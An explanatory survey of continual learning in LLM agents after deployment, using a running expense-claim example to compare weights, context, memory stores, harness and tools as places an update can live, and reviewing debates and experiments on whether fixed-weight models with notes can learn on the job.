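# Autonomous learning and generalisation in LLM agents after deployment

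## What it means for an agent to keep learning after release

Continual learning in an AI agent means improving through lasting changes that happen during real work, without losing earlier abilities. Few agents do much of it. Most run on a large language model that stopped learning before its release, so an agent that is skilled at searching files, writing code and filling in forms may still lose most of what it worked out on one job before the next begins. Engineers work around this in several ways, from keeping a text file of reminders to retraining the model regularly, and they disagree about which of these count as learning.

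### Models, weights and the agent loop

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, each time computing which pieces are likely to come next. These probabilities depend on its weights, the numbers inside the network, of which a large model has billions. Training sets the weights by giving the network examples, or scoring its attempts at tasks, and adjusting the weights slightly to make better output more probable. After training, the developer normally leaves the weights unchanged. Deployment is the period that follows, when the model does real work for users or for the developer's own staff.

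Training and deployment are largely separate. As a result, "deployed models do not learn from user interaction", according to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. This is why a safety institute can test a fixed model and rely on the result until the next update. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The article says this is good for now, because bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback.

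An agent needs a program around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request and some instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, and repeats this until the model returns an answer. With every new message, the harness includes the earlier conversation in the prompt.

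That prompt has a maximum length, the context window, and hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then uses compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter stand-in so the agent can continue. The weights stay the same throughout, so whatever the agent learns is in the text of the prompt. Adapting to examples or feedback in that text is called in-context learning.

### A correction on Monday

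Suppose a company has an agent that checks expense claims. It approves an £82 dinner with a client. Priya, who runs the accounts, tells it that client dinners over £50 need the names of everyone at the table, because the company has to separate what it spent on clients from what it spent on staff. The agent reopens the claim and asks for the names. Later in the same conversation, another client dinner comes in, and the agent asks for the names without being told to.

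*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of online posts about how continual learning would affect safety, offers a widely usable definition. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. A persistent update is a change that still affects the agent after the current task or session ends. If an agent improves during a session on Monday but starts afresh on Tuesday, that improvement was not a persistent update.

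The posts treat that criterion as more or less yes-or-no, then add a graded one. An agent is an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates, and keeps its existing capabilities. For the expense agent, frequency is how many of Priya's corrections lead to any update, and efficiency is whether it needs one correction or forty. If it now asks for attendees but has started to get mileage rates wrong, it has lost an existing capability, however quickly it learned the dinner rule.

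Whether an agent learns continually is partly a matter of degree. The same posts count in-context learning over a very long context as continual learning, but as a weaker form than a change to the weights that persists indefinitely. If an expense agent's single session ran for six months, its conversation would be hard to distinguish from a memory.

### Five places where an update can live

The posts list five components of an agent that can take a persistent update. Priya's correction could end up in any of them.

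| Place | What changes after the correction | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training on Monday's exchange shifts numbers in the network, or in a small add-on to it | Until later training alters it | Restore an earlier copy of the weights |
| Context window | Priya's message stays in the text that the model processes | Until the session ends or compaction drops it | Start a new session |
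| Memory bank | A note, or a record of the corrected claim, goes into a store outside the model | Until someone, or the agent, edits it | Delete the entry |
| Harness | The program gains a step that sends every client dinner over £50 to an attendee check | Until someone changes the code | Restore the old code |
| Tools | The agent gains a function that compares the names on a claim with the staff directory | Until someone removes it | Remove the function |

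Other authors divide the agent differently. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, a post on the site of the software company LangChain, Chase (2026) lists only three layers: the model, the harness (with the instructions and tools that are always part of it) and the context. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the network's internal activations, which some systems save and reload, a separate category, whereas in the list of five they are one kind of memory bank. Saved activations are quick to reuse, but they work only with the model that produced them and people can barely inspect them.

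Each place to store a lesson has trade-offs. Text in the context window takes effect at once, but space is limited and performance can drop as the text grows. A memory bank survives the session, and Priya can read it, correct it and keep old versions. However, the agent has to search it and can't use a note that the search misses. A change to the weights needs no search, but it is slow and expensive to make. Once training has spread a lesson across the network, finding where it came from or removing it alone is much harder than deleting a line from a file.

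### The same thing in symbols

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, give a compact formal version. The agent has a state (θ, M). The letter θ stands for the weights, and M for everything else that persists: notes, stored skills and other lasting parts of the harness. Tasks arrive one after another. On task number t the agent makes one attempt, and the user gives one piece of feedback. The history Hₜ contains every task so far, the starting conditions, the full record of each attempt and the feedback on it. An update rule U then produces the next state:

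(θₜ, Mₜ) = U(θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

In the example, the first task is the £82 dinner and the feedback is Priya's message. If an agent has no memory, its update rule U does nothing, so its state on Tuesday is still (θ₀, M₀). If the agent writes a note, M₁ differs from M₀ while θ₁ equals θ₀. Retraining changes θ. During a task, the contents of the context window belong to the record of the attempt, and they enter M only if something from them is kept after the task. To measure how well U works, Tan and colleagues compare the learning agent with a frozen copy on the same tasks.

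The limit of one attempt and one piece of feedback is an important difference from training before release, when a developer can let a model try the same task many times and score each attempt. Priya corrects a single decision and will not mark eight versions of it.

It may seem odd that an agent with fixed weights can change its behaviour at all. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that stores reusable skills, writes the behaviour of such a system as a sum over stored items:

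π(a | s, Mₜ) = Σ μ(c | s, Mₜ) · p(a | s, c)

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The factor μ is the probability that the search step fetches item c from memory, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes action a once it has s and c in its prompt. The sum runs over all items c in memory. The function p never changes, but a new note changes what the search can fetch, so the probability that the agent asks for names can go from near zero on Monday to near one on Tuesday. The agent can still fail, either because the search misses the note (μ is small) or because the model receives the note and acts wrongly (p is small).

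Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, object to calling this learning in the full sense. They compare the agent to a person who has a lesson only when consulting a diary, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson has it everywhere. Their test is to withhold the notes and see what remains, and with θₜ = θ₀, nothing does. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* instead judges memory by whether it improves later actions, without requiring constant changes to the weights. Both papers accept that M improves while θ stays fixed, but they disagree about which change counts as learning. Counting a lasting change to either as learning seems the better convention, because it leaves experiments to decide which works, though Xu and colleagues are right that people often report progress in M as if the model itself had become more capable.

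### Does it last, who directs it, and how far does it carry?

Discussions of agents that "learn on their own" tend to merge these questions, and the answers can come apart.

Take duration first. On Tuesday a third client dinner arrives, £95, no names. Three versions of the agent handle it.

- The **tool-using assistant** begins a new session with the same weights and no record of Monday. It approves the claim, and Priya types the correction again. It might get the claim right if the company's expense policy is in a folder that it can search, but then it could have done so on Monday too, and a lucky search is not a lesson.
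- The **note-keeping agent** finds "client dinners over £50: ask for names of attendees" in its notes and asks for them.
- The **agent with updated weights** asks for the names with no note in its prompt, provided that the overnight training worked. One correction is thin material for training, so it may not have.

The example so far leaves open who directed the learning. A developer might have collected Monday's exchange along with thousands of others and trained the next release on them. Priya might have typed the rule into an instruction file herself, or the agent might have written its own note when she corrected it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both files that users write and files that the agent writes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. A more autonomous agent might review a month of returned claims unprompted, find the pattern, test a fix and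 rewrite its own harness.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, build this scale into their definition. A self-evolving agent must change because of its own experience, the change must persist and affect its behaviour, and the system must be able to explore or start learning by itself. They call learning passive if only outside data or schedules trigger it, and active if the agent initiates it. Priya's hand-typed rule would not meet this definition, even if her agent behaved on Tuesday exactly like one that had written its own note. Gao and colleagues concede that fully autonomous self-evolution is an aspiration rather than the norm, so they include early forms as "proto-evolution".

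How much an agent directs its own learning is also separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision that need not depend on capability. Similarly, a company can prevent a very capable model from writing to its own memory, or let a weak one rewrite its notes every hour.

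### A claim of a new kind

Generalisation means doing well on tasks that differ from those on which a skill was learned. On Wednesday an employee claims £240 for concert tickets, two for clients and two for colleagues. Priya's reason applies to tickets as well as dinners, because the company must again separate the clients' share from the staff's.

The tool-using assistant does no better than it did on Monday. The note-keeping agent's performance depends largely on how its note is worded. A search for "concert tickets" may not find a note about dinners, and even if it does, the model may not see that the rule also covers tickets. A note that includes the reason ("anything we spend on entertaining clients, because we have to split out their share") generalises further. But if the note were worded too broadly, as "meals over £50 need names", the agent would hold up an engineer's claim for a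 £60 supper eaten alone at an airport hotel. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in agents that repeatedly condense their experience. Their summaries can lose the conditions under which a lesson applies, and the overgeneral entries then interfere with related tasks.

The agent with updated weights might treat the concert correctly without a note, if training changed how it handles client entertainment in general. It might equally have learned to ask for names whenever a receipt says "restaurant". Nobody can tell which by reading the weights as Priya can read a note, so someone has to test the agent on new claims.

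Xu and colleagues have a theorem about when stored examples carry less far than trained weights. Suppose that claims involve k basic features (a client was present, the expense arose abroad, the amount exceeded a limit) and that the right treatment depends on pairs of them. There are N = k(k−1)/2 pairs. The agent has n stored examples, each covering a different pair, and gets those pairs right. On pairs that it has never met, the frozen model, with examples in its prompt, is right at most a fraction ᾱ of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

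n/N + (1 − n/N) · ᾱ

With 20 features there are 190 pairs. If ᾱ is 0.7 and the company wants 90% accuracy, the agent must store at least 127 of the 190 cases. This number grows roughly with the square of k. For a suitable learner that changes its weights, the number of examples needed depends instead on how complicated the underlying rule is, and a simple rule can require far fewer.

The result depends on ᾱ, how often the frozen model already handles unseen pairs correctly. At 90%, the bound falls to zero and the theorem no longer shows a gap between the two methods, as Xu and colleagues note. They expect the gap to matter for rules that were rare or absent in training, such as a company's private conventions. Even then, writing down the reason behind a rule can raise ᾱ a good deal, so the result applies most strongly to an agent that stores cases without stating the principle. The theorem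 also assumes a "suitable learner", and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested frontier models with equal computing power on both sides.

A new domain is further from the original task. Next month the company gives the same agent supplier invoices to check. The agent might do well from the first day, but that alone is no evidence that Monday's lesson carried over. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses "generality" for an agent's ability to operate across different roles, contexts and tasks, and that ability can come entirely from a model's original training. The lesson has carried over only if the agent handles invoices better *because* of what happened with the dinners.

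### What an update can break

Stability is the ability to keep what was learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new. The two conflict in a neural network because the same weights serve many tasks. For example, training on client dinners changes weights that the mileage calculation also depends on, and nothing in the new examples restores them. The result can be catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traces the finding to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and contrasts artificial networks with people, who can add skills step by step without ruining earlier ones.

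Forgetting happens when new learning interferes with old. Earlier training can also interfere with later learning by leaving a network less able to learn new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* rates this problem as just as bad as forgetting for a continual learner. An expense agent could remember every old rule and still slowly lose the ability to learn new ones.

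Storing what an agent learns as notes, without changing its weights, avoids this kind of damage to the network, but the agent can still forget. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds the same tension between stability and plasticity in the stored text. As the store grows, newer notes can outrank older ones in the search, so the agent may no longer find the dinner rule even though it is still in the file. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

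Notes can also conflict. On Thursday Priya lets one client dinner through without names because the client's assistant is off sick. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) redefines the older terms "plasticity" and "stability" for cases like this. Plasticity is adopting a valid, lasting update in place of the old rule, as the agent should have done on Monday. Stability is keeping an established rule when the newer evidence is a passing exception, as it should do on Thursday. Both messages came from Priya and contradicted what the agent had been doing, so an agent that always trusts the latest message gets Thursday's wrong.

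### Does learning separate agents from assistants?

A common way of ranking AI agents places learning near the top, as an ability that advanced agents have in addition to tool use. *Levels of AI Agents* (Huang, 2024) gives a clear example, modelled on the levels of driving automation. Level 3 agents run on a language model and have memory and reflection. Level 4 adds "autonomous learning & generalization", and level 5 adds personality and collaboration between agents.

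One problem is that Huang's level 4 includes in-context learning from a few examples, which an ordinary chat assistant does whenever a user pastes in two samples and asks for a third. It also includes agents that build up a library of skills, which is hard to distinguish from the memory of level 3. Huang's example of generalisation is a modest one, in which an agent applies a skill learned on Yahoo search to Google search.

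Engineers generally don't require a system to learn before they call it an agent. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In Willison's view, the loop already provides short-term memory, since each step stays in the conversation, and long-term memory is best added as a few more tools. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) shows that usage varies across the industry. GitHub's definition mentions learning from data and Microsoft's lists memory, while one from Anthropic requires only that the model direct its own process and use of tools.

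So the premise is true only to a degree. The plain assistant did adapt on Monday for the length of the conversation, but it had no way to carry the correction into Tuesday. Adding one can be a small change. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that turns the notes the agent writes on or off, and changing it doesn't alter the underlying model.

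## Arguments and expert opinion on whether fixed models can learn enough

People who build or study AI agents disagree about whether an agent can learn a job while its weights stay fixed. Some expect an agent to learn everything a job needs through notes and long contexts. Others think a model can't master new ideas unless its weights change, or that agents should learn from their own experience from the start. Still others expect ordinary training, repeated every few months, to bring major advances before anyone settles the question. Most of these views rest on argument rather than experiment, and nearly all of them predate the models of autumn 2026.

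### Patel's saxophone lesson

Much of the debate goes back to an essay that podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published in June on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten. The rating bothered Patel less than the models' failure to improve with practice from one session to the next. They did improve within a session. After Patel threw out a bad paragraph and showed the model a replacement, its next suggestions could be good, but the model lost that understanding by the next session.

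Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. He argues that no student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Patel assumes that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements. He also assumes that users can teach a model only through text, and that text can't convey most of what a practised worker knows. He concludes that models will do many subtasks passably without replacing the employee. Patel thought that if progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's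 podcast that we should expect white-collar jobs to be automated within five years even if progress stalled.

Patel's claim about text is the doubtful one. Playing the saxophone is a physical skill, but a video editor can write down at least some of what makes a good clip. Patel allows that software engineering may be an exception because it is mostly text. The essay also supplies a fair test, which is whether an AI video editor can understand a channel and its audience after six months as well as a human would. If an agent with fixed weights and good notes managed that, Patel would be wrong about text.

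Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job this well by 2032. In a December 2025 update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. Patel expected this to be real progress, but thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years.

### The case for text

Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, argued the opposite in December 2025. In the (θ, M) notation from the previous section, it would mostly leave the weights θ unchanged and change the text stored in M instead.

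Its main reason is that when a better model comes out, a company can give it a folder of notes on the first day, whereas lessons trained into the old model have to be trained again. Written feedback also contains more information than a training score. A sentence from Priya, who corrected the expense agent, gives the reason for the correction, which a reward of 0.3 does not. A developer that wanted to train on the work of millions of users would also need a separate model for each user, or would have to mix their private experience into shared weights.

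*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post from early 2026, adds a division of labour. Notes and documentation hold what the agent has found out about its particular job, while each new model release brings the gains in general intelligence. The post checks whether the notes would fit. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the task in hand needs half of them. If the agent does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of permanent notes from each, it fills the other half in

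500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then a new release may be due, and the newer model can compress the old notes. The author considers 1,000 tokens per task very high, since most notes can point to longer files on disk. At 100 tokens per task, the space lasts more than a year.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would look through old projects on the same computer and reuse what it found, such as a data-preparation step that had caused trouble two months before. Ball struggled to see how this differed from learning on the job. Zvi had already been less sceptical than Patel on many points in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. That same February, he expected skills and context to solve continual learning well enough, and thought this would be clear within the year.

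The case for text is weakest where the agent has to write the notes. Letta conceded in *Towards Agents That Learn* (June 2026) that models are excellent at using context but "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks", so a long-lived agent's memory can degrade. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that writing a good note is hard because the model has to separate what it learned from today's work from what it knew from training, then guess how a fresh copy will read the note. It proposes training this skill directly, though the author had not tried it. After a task, the model would write notes, and a new copy would use them to attempt other tasks. The reward would depend on how well both copies did, minus a penalty for length. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note.

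This position is also closer to its rivals than the slogans suggest. Under the forum post's scheme, the weights still change every few months, when a developer releases a new model. The author points out that if the interval shrank to an hour, the result would be continual learning by any definition. Letta likewise expects that agents will eventually distil their text memories into weights, for efficiency. But both deny that the weights have to change between releases.

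The view that fixed models can learn enough would look wrong if agents with well-kept notes stopped improving after a few weeks while otherwise identical agents trained on the same experience kept improving. Tests that follow an agent through a series of tasks, such as EBR-bench, can at least show whether the notes help.

### Can a frozen model learn linear algebra?

Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that the case for having models learn through written notes confuses two problems. The first is losing track of information, such as a client's preferences, which notes may well solve. The second is failing to develop new concepts and ways of thinking that later concepts build on. Byrnes writes that no system of scratchpads could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old needs to become a world expert.

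The post's title refers to a thought experiment in which a program learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its weights as it plays, and goes from hopeless to expert over a million steps. Meanwhile, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trains to predict the program's moves. The transformer then plays the game itself with its weights frozen. Byrnes expects it to imitate the play it saw but not to keep improving past that point the way the original program could. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing input. Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a few such changes, perhaps equivalent to what a person learns in a minute.

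The discussion under the post centers on a second example, a model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed and then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. The reasoning is that a transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and within a single pass information moves only up the stack. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, so the model has to work out these ideas in order. When all of them are new, it may run out of layers. Unlike a human student, who changes while studying, the model starts again at the bottom layer with the same weights for each new word, so any notes it writes to itself are as unintelligible to it as the textbooks.

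One commenter replied that a model can get around this limit by writing. It can put what its upper layers have worked out into words, which then enter the bottom layer on the next pass. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's notes only add more text to them.

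Byrnes and the commenter disagree about whether any text could let a frozen model grasp a deep new concept in one pass. The architecture does limit depth, but the claim that no text can get around this limit is a conjecture, and Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The commenter agreed that models of the time would fail it but thought a near-future model might pass.

Byrnes offers some indirect evidence. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if concepts have to be in the weights. In early 2026, mathematicians also seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new conceptual frames, but AI has done so much in mathematics since then that this observation needs rechecking.

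The closest thing to a real test involves Talkie, a model that knows almost nothing about the world after 1930. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* uses Talkie to support Byrnes's view. The paper predicts that Talkie would be much better at producing useful scientific ideas if it were trained on modern data than if it were given a ten-million-token context window filled with modern science.

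In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They gave models of this kind, at several sizes, a few example Python functions and then a programming problem, with a hundred attempts at each problem. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Scores rose slowly but steadily with scale.

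This is consistent with Byrnes's prediction but is only weak evidence for it. Talkie was given a few functions rather than a textbook, and it is a small model trained largely on poor scans of old books. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power, or about 70% after simple cleaning of the text. A better test would use a much larger model of the same kind, with a programming course in its context. If it learned to write substantial programs of a kind the course did not cover, Byrnes would have to give up the claim about linear algebra.

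Even if models need new weights to learn enough, the methods for this may not take long to develop. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Byrnes expects someone to eventually invent a real continual learning algorithm, and explicitly does not conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

### Experience from the start

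Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the phrase "continual learning". He says that all learning is continual and that the rest of the field has become strange. He and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating human data was reaching its limits. They wanted agents that learn over long streams of experience from the effects of their own actions, with rewards from the world instead of human judges.

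Sutton's reason is the big world hypothesis, which his former student Khurram Javed wrote up as a paper. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, both argued that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents, and two systems of equal size could not fully model each other. On their view, every agent has to rely on severe approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. The agent therefore has to learn again when it moves or the world changes, however much it was trained before release.

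The interviewers, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, objected. Huang said that developers can generate unlimited artificial data and that several newer self-driving companies trained mostly in simulation. Javed answered that human engineers had to build those simulators, notice where they differed from real roads and fix them, whereas an agent that learned its own model of the world could correct it without an engineer. Javed gave the example of a drone that has to navigate by echoes, like a bat. Somebody would have to understand that problem before generating the right artificial data for it, but the drone could learn from its own flights.

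Huang also raised the example of Cursor, a company whose code-completion model gets new weights from user feedback. Javed agreed that this is continual learning but called it an inefficient way to teach a model something specific, because the update pools data from many people. Updating a whole model on one person's example instead causes catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls "totally curable". The cure would give every weight its own learned rate of change. It would also keep adding new random units, as in continual backpropagation, an algorithm Sutton had published earlier with other colleagues. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) presents similar ideas. It outlines Sutton's design for an agent that learns continually in every part and builds its own abstractions.

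One can accept the big world hypothesis without accepting that agents must constantly update their weights. An agent in a changing world does have to keep adapting, but notes and regular model releases are also ways to adapt, and Javed grants that some of what an agent learns can stay in its context. It doesn't follow from the hypothesis that these methods are too slow or too shallow. If an agent with fixed weights kept pace over months in a changing environment with one that updated its weights constantly, that would count against Sutton and Javed's argument.

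Their own alternative was still largely a plan in 2026, and the two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build it. Javed said that existing models could not simply switch to the new algorithms, so someone would have to train a new one from scratch, and that results would almost certainly get worse before they got better. The eventual aim is a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, which Javed called impossible with current technology. Like Letta, they have a financial interest. Sutton mentioned in the interview that they had talked with the hosts that day about investing.

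### Getting by on broad training

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay in June 2025. Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought other weaknesses were holding models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, models could not yet match what a person could do in three hours, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. Greenblatt thought better training could fix these problems without continual learning.

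The following months mostly confirmed this. By early 2026, Byrnes and a commenter were discussing how models handled tasks that take an expert eight hours, and models have since handled longer ones. Byrnes's explanation actually supports Greenblatt. He says a model has read so much code, perhaps two billion lines, that it can do an eight-hour programming task by recombining what it knows, where a person would have to learn something.

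Greenblatt also questioned whether there is a sharp line between training and human learning. People at work notice that something went well or badly, then adjust. An AI could do the same with reinforcement learning, and Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks. Models were worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning much from each example, but these were differences of degree, and models were improving at both. Developers can also make up for slow learning with volume. If teaching a model a lesson takes a thousand times the resources needed to teach a person, but a million copies then use it, the resources used per copy are still small. Greenblatt therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning from few examples.

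Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, reached a similar conclusion in another reply. Patel had forecast human-like learning on the job for 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028. He expected broad training to produce superhuman programmers first. They would speed up AI research, which would then produce continual learning, among other things. If so, Patel has the order backwards. A reply to Byrnes argued that AI research has so many easy improvements left, within fields that models already know, that automating it may not require anything as hard as learning linear algebra from scratch.

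By December 2025 Patel had an answer to this, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Labs were paying for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not imminent, because people don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use.

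The dilemma doesn't cover the possibility that models fall well short of a human learner and still transform software or science. It is a stronger argument against the view that broad training will cover every job. A developer can prepare a model for Excel, which millions of people use, but not for Priya's rule about client dinners, and many firms rely largely on rules like that. Broad training also works best where someone can check the answers. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo's position would be weaker if each new release did much better on public tasks but no better on long private work, where only local experience helps.

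### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Greenblatt and Patel agree on many of the facts. Some of what still divides them is a question about what to measure, and François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, had proposed an answer in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

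generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are how much of the solution the system had before it began to learn. Experience is how much relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system had to work out because its experience did not supply it. The full definition also weights the tasks and covers different possible courses of training.

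Two agents might both check supplier invoices with 95% accuracy, one after practising on a million invoices just like those in the test, and the other after seeing five from a different supplier. Although they are equally skilled, the first scores close to zero on Chollet's measure because its practice covered everything in the test. Generalisation is in the numerator of that measure, so an agent that doesn't generalise scores zero, however skilled it is. Chollet criticises ordinary benchmarks because a developer can achieve a high score on them with enough data or built-in knowledge.

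By Chollet's definition, broad training makes a model more useful without necessarily making it more intelligent. It gives the model more prior knowledge, so the model needs less experience on the job. An employer may not care about the difference, since an agent that already knows the work doesn't have to learn it. But learning efficiency matters most for work that no training data covers, such as a new field or one firm's habits, and Patel, Byrnes and Sutton are thinking mainly of such cases. If efficiency scores didn't predict how well agents cope with unfamiliar work, there would be little reason to prefer Chollet's definition to a plain measure of skill.

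The definition is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can say exactly how much of a solution was in its training text. One way around this is to test agents in environments designed to be unfamiliar, as in ARC-AGI-3, from the foundation that Chollet co-founded. The definition also doesn't depend on whether an agent stores what it learns in notes or in weights. An agent that needed only one correction from Priya would score well either way.

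### A survey of nine people

Before publishing *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* in 2026, its authors sent a draft and questions to AI safety researchers. Ten replied, and one asked to keep their answers private. Five of the other nine gave their names: Nikola Jurkovic of METR, which measures AI capabilities; Alex Mallen of Redwood Research; two PhD students; and an undergraduate who was also a research fellow at Redwood.

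Five of the seven people who answered put the chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years below 50%, and three put it below 30%. Four of six thought it more than 50% likely that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners. "Transformative" meant able to do most of the world's full-time jobs or work worth over half of all wages. The highest and lowest answers to each forecasting question were 70 percentage points apart.

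Some of that spread may come from the wording, since people who expect the same future could give very different numbers if they had different definitions in mind. One respondent, who gave 40% for widespread agents, would have said 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Two thought the draft definition seemed to count only changes to the weights, which would rule out an agent that writes skills for itself.

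The paper describes its survey as fairly low-effort, and the results can show very little. Even if the seven respondents had been a random sample of all AI safety researchers, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 96%, at the 95% confidence level. In fact, its authors chose whom to ask, and the respondents had just read a draft that argued for particular conclusions.

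The series also includes public forecasts from better-known researchers, who don't agree any more closely. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed continual learning among the problems with agents that would take about a decade to work through. Two months later Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said it would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

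## Experiments with learning stored as text and code

An agent with fixed weights can still improve if its program saves information between tasks. Researchers have tried saving facts, advice, records of past attempts and working software. Most of these methods raise scores on tasks similar to those the agent has already done. There is less evidence that they help with less similar tasks, and in a November 2026 test on a small model, two such methods brought little benefit or did harm while the agent worked.

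### Six steps that leave the weights alone

Priya's expense agent shows the whole cycle. The agent approves the £82 dinner, and Priya's message is the feedback. A model, often the same one that approved the dinner, reads the record of the job and extracts the lesson that client dinners over £50 need names. The harness stores this lesson. When another claim arrives, the harness retrieves whatever looks relevant and adds it to the prompt, and the model applies it. Any of these steps can fail on its own.

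In the (θ, M) notation, each job changes M but not θ. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a paper on AI tutoring in Vietnam, points out that this leaves open how the agent produces its edits and which entries it uses once the store has grown large. Methods differ mostly in these two choices.

The test tasks determine what these experiments can show. A higher score shows that an agent can reuse what it stored if it is retrying a task, and that it can generalise to similar tasks if the tasks are new but involve the same website or apps. Few studies test generalisation to less similar tasks.

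Later experiments followed the pattern of three systems from 2023. Reflexion has an agent criticise its own attempt and puts the critique in the prompt for the next one. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fails to open a door and notes that it should find the key first. The next attempt is at the same task, so this is reuse. ExpeL collected attempts at a set of training tasks, drew general advice from the successes and failures, and applied the advice to new tasks. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, stored its lessons as code. It saved each program that worked, along with a description, so that later programs could call it. Its developers also tested the saved programs on new goals in a fresh Minecraft world, which is generalisation within one game.

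### Remembering facts

Mem0 is a memory store for agents, made by a company of the same name. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by people at the company, describes how it works. After each exchange, a model reads the two new messages, ten earlier ones and a summary of the conversation, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten stored memories closest in meaning. The model then adds the fact as a new memory, uses it to extend an existing one, deletes a memory that it contradicts, or does nothing.

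After Priya's correction on Monday, the model would add a rule to memory. When she lets one dinner through without names on Thursday, the model could mistake this for a contradiction and delete the rule. A second version of Mem0 stores memories as a network of people, things and relationships, and marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of erasing them.

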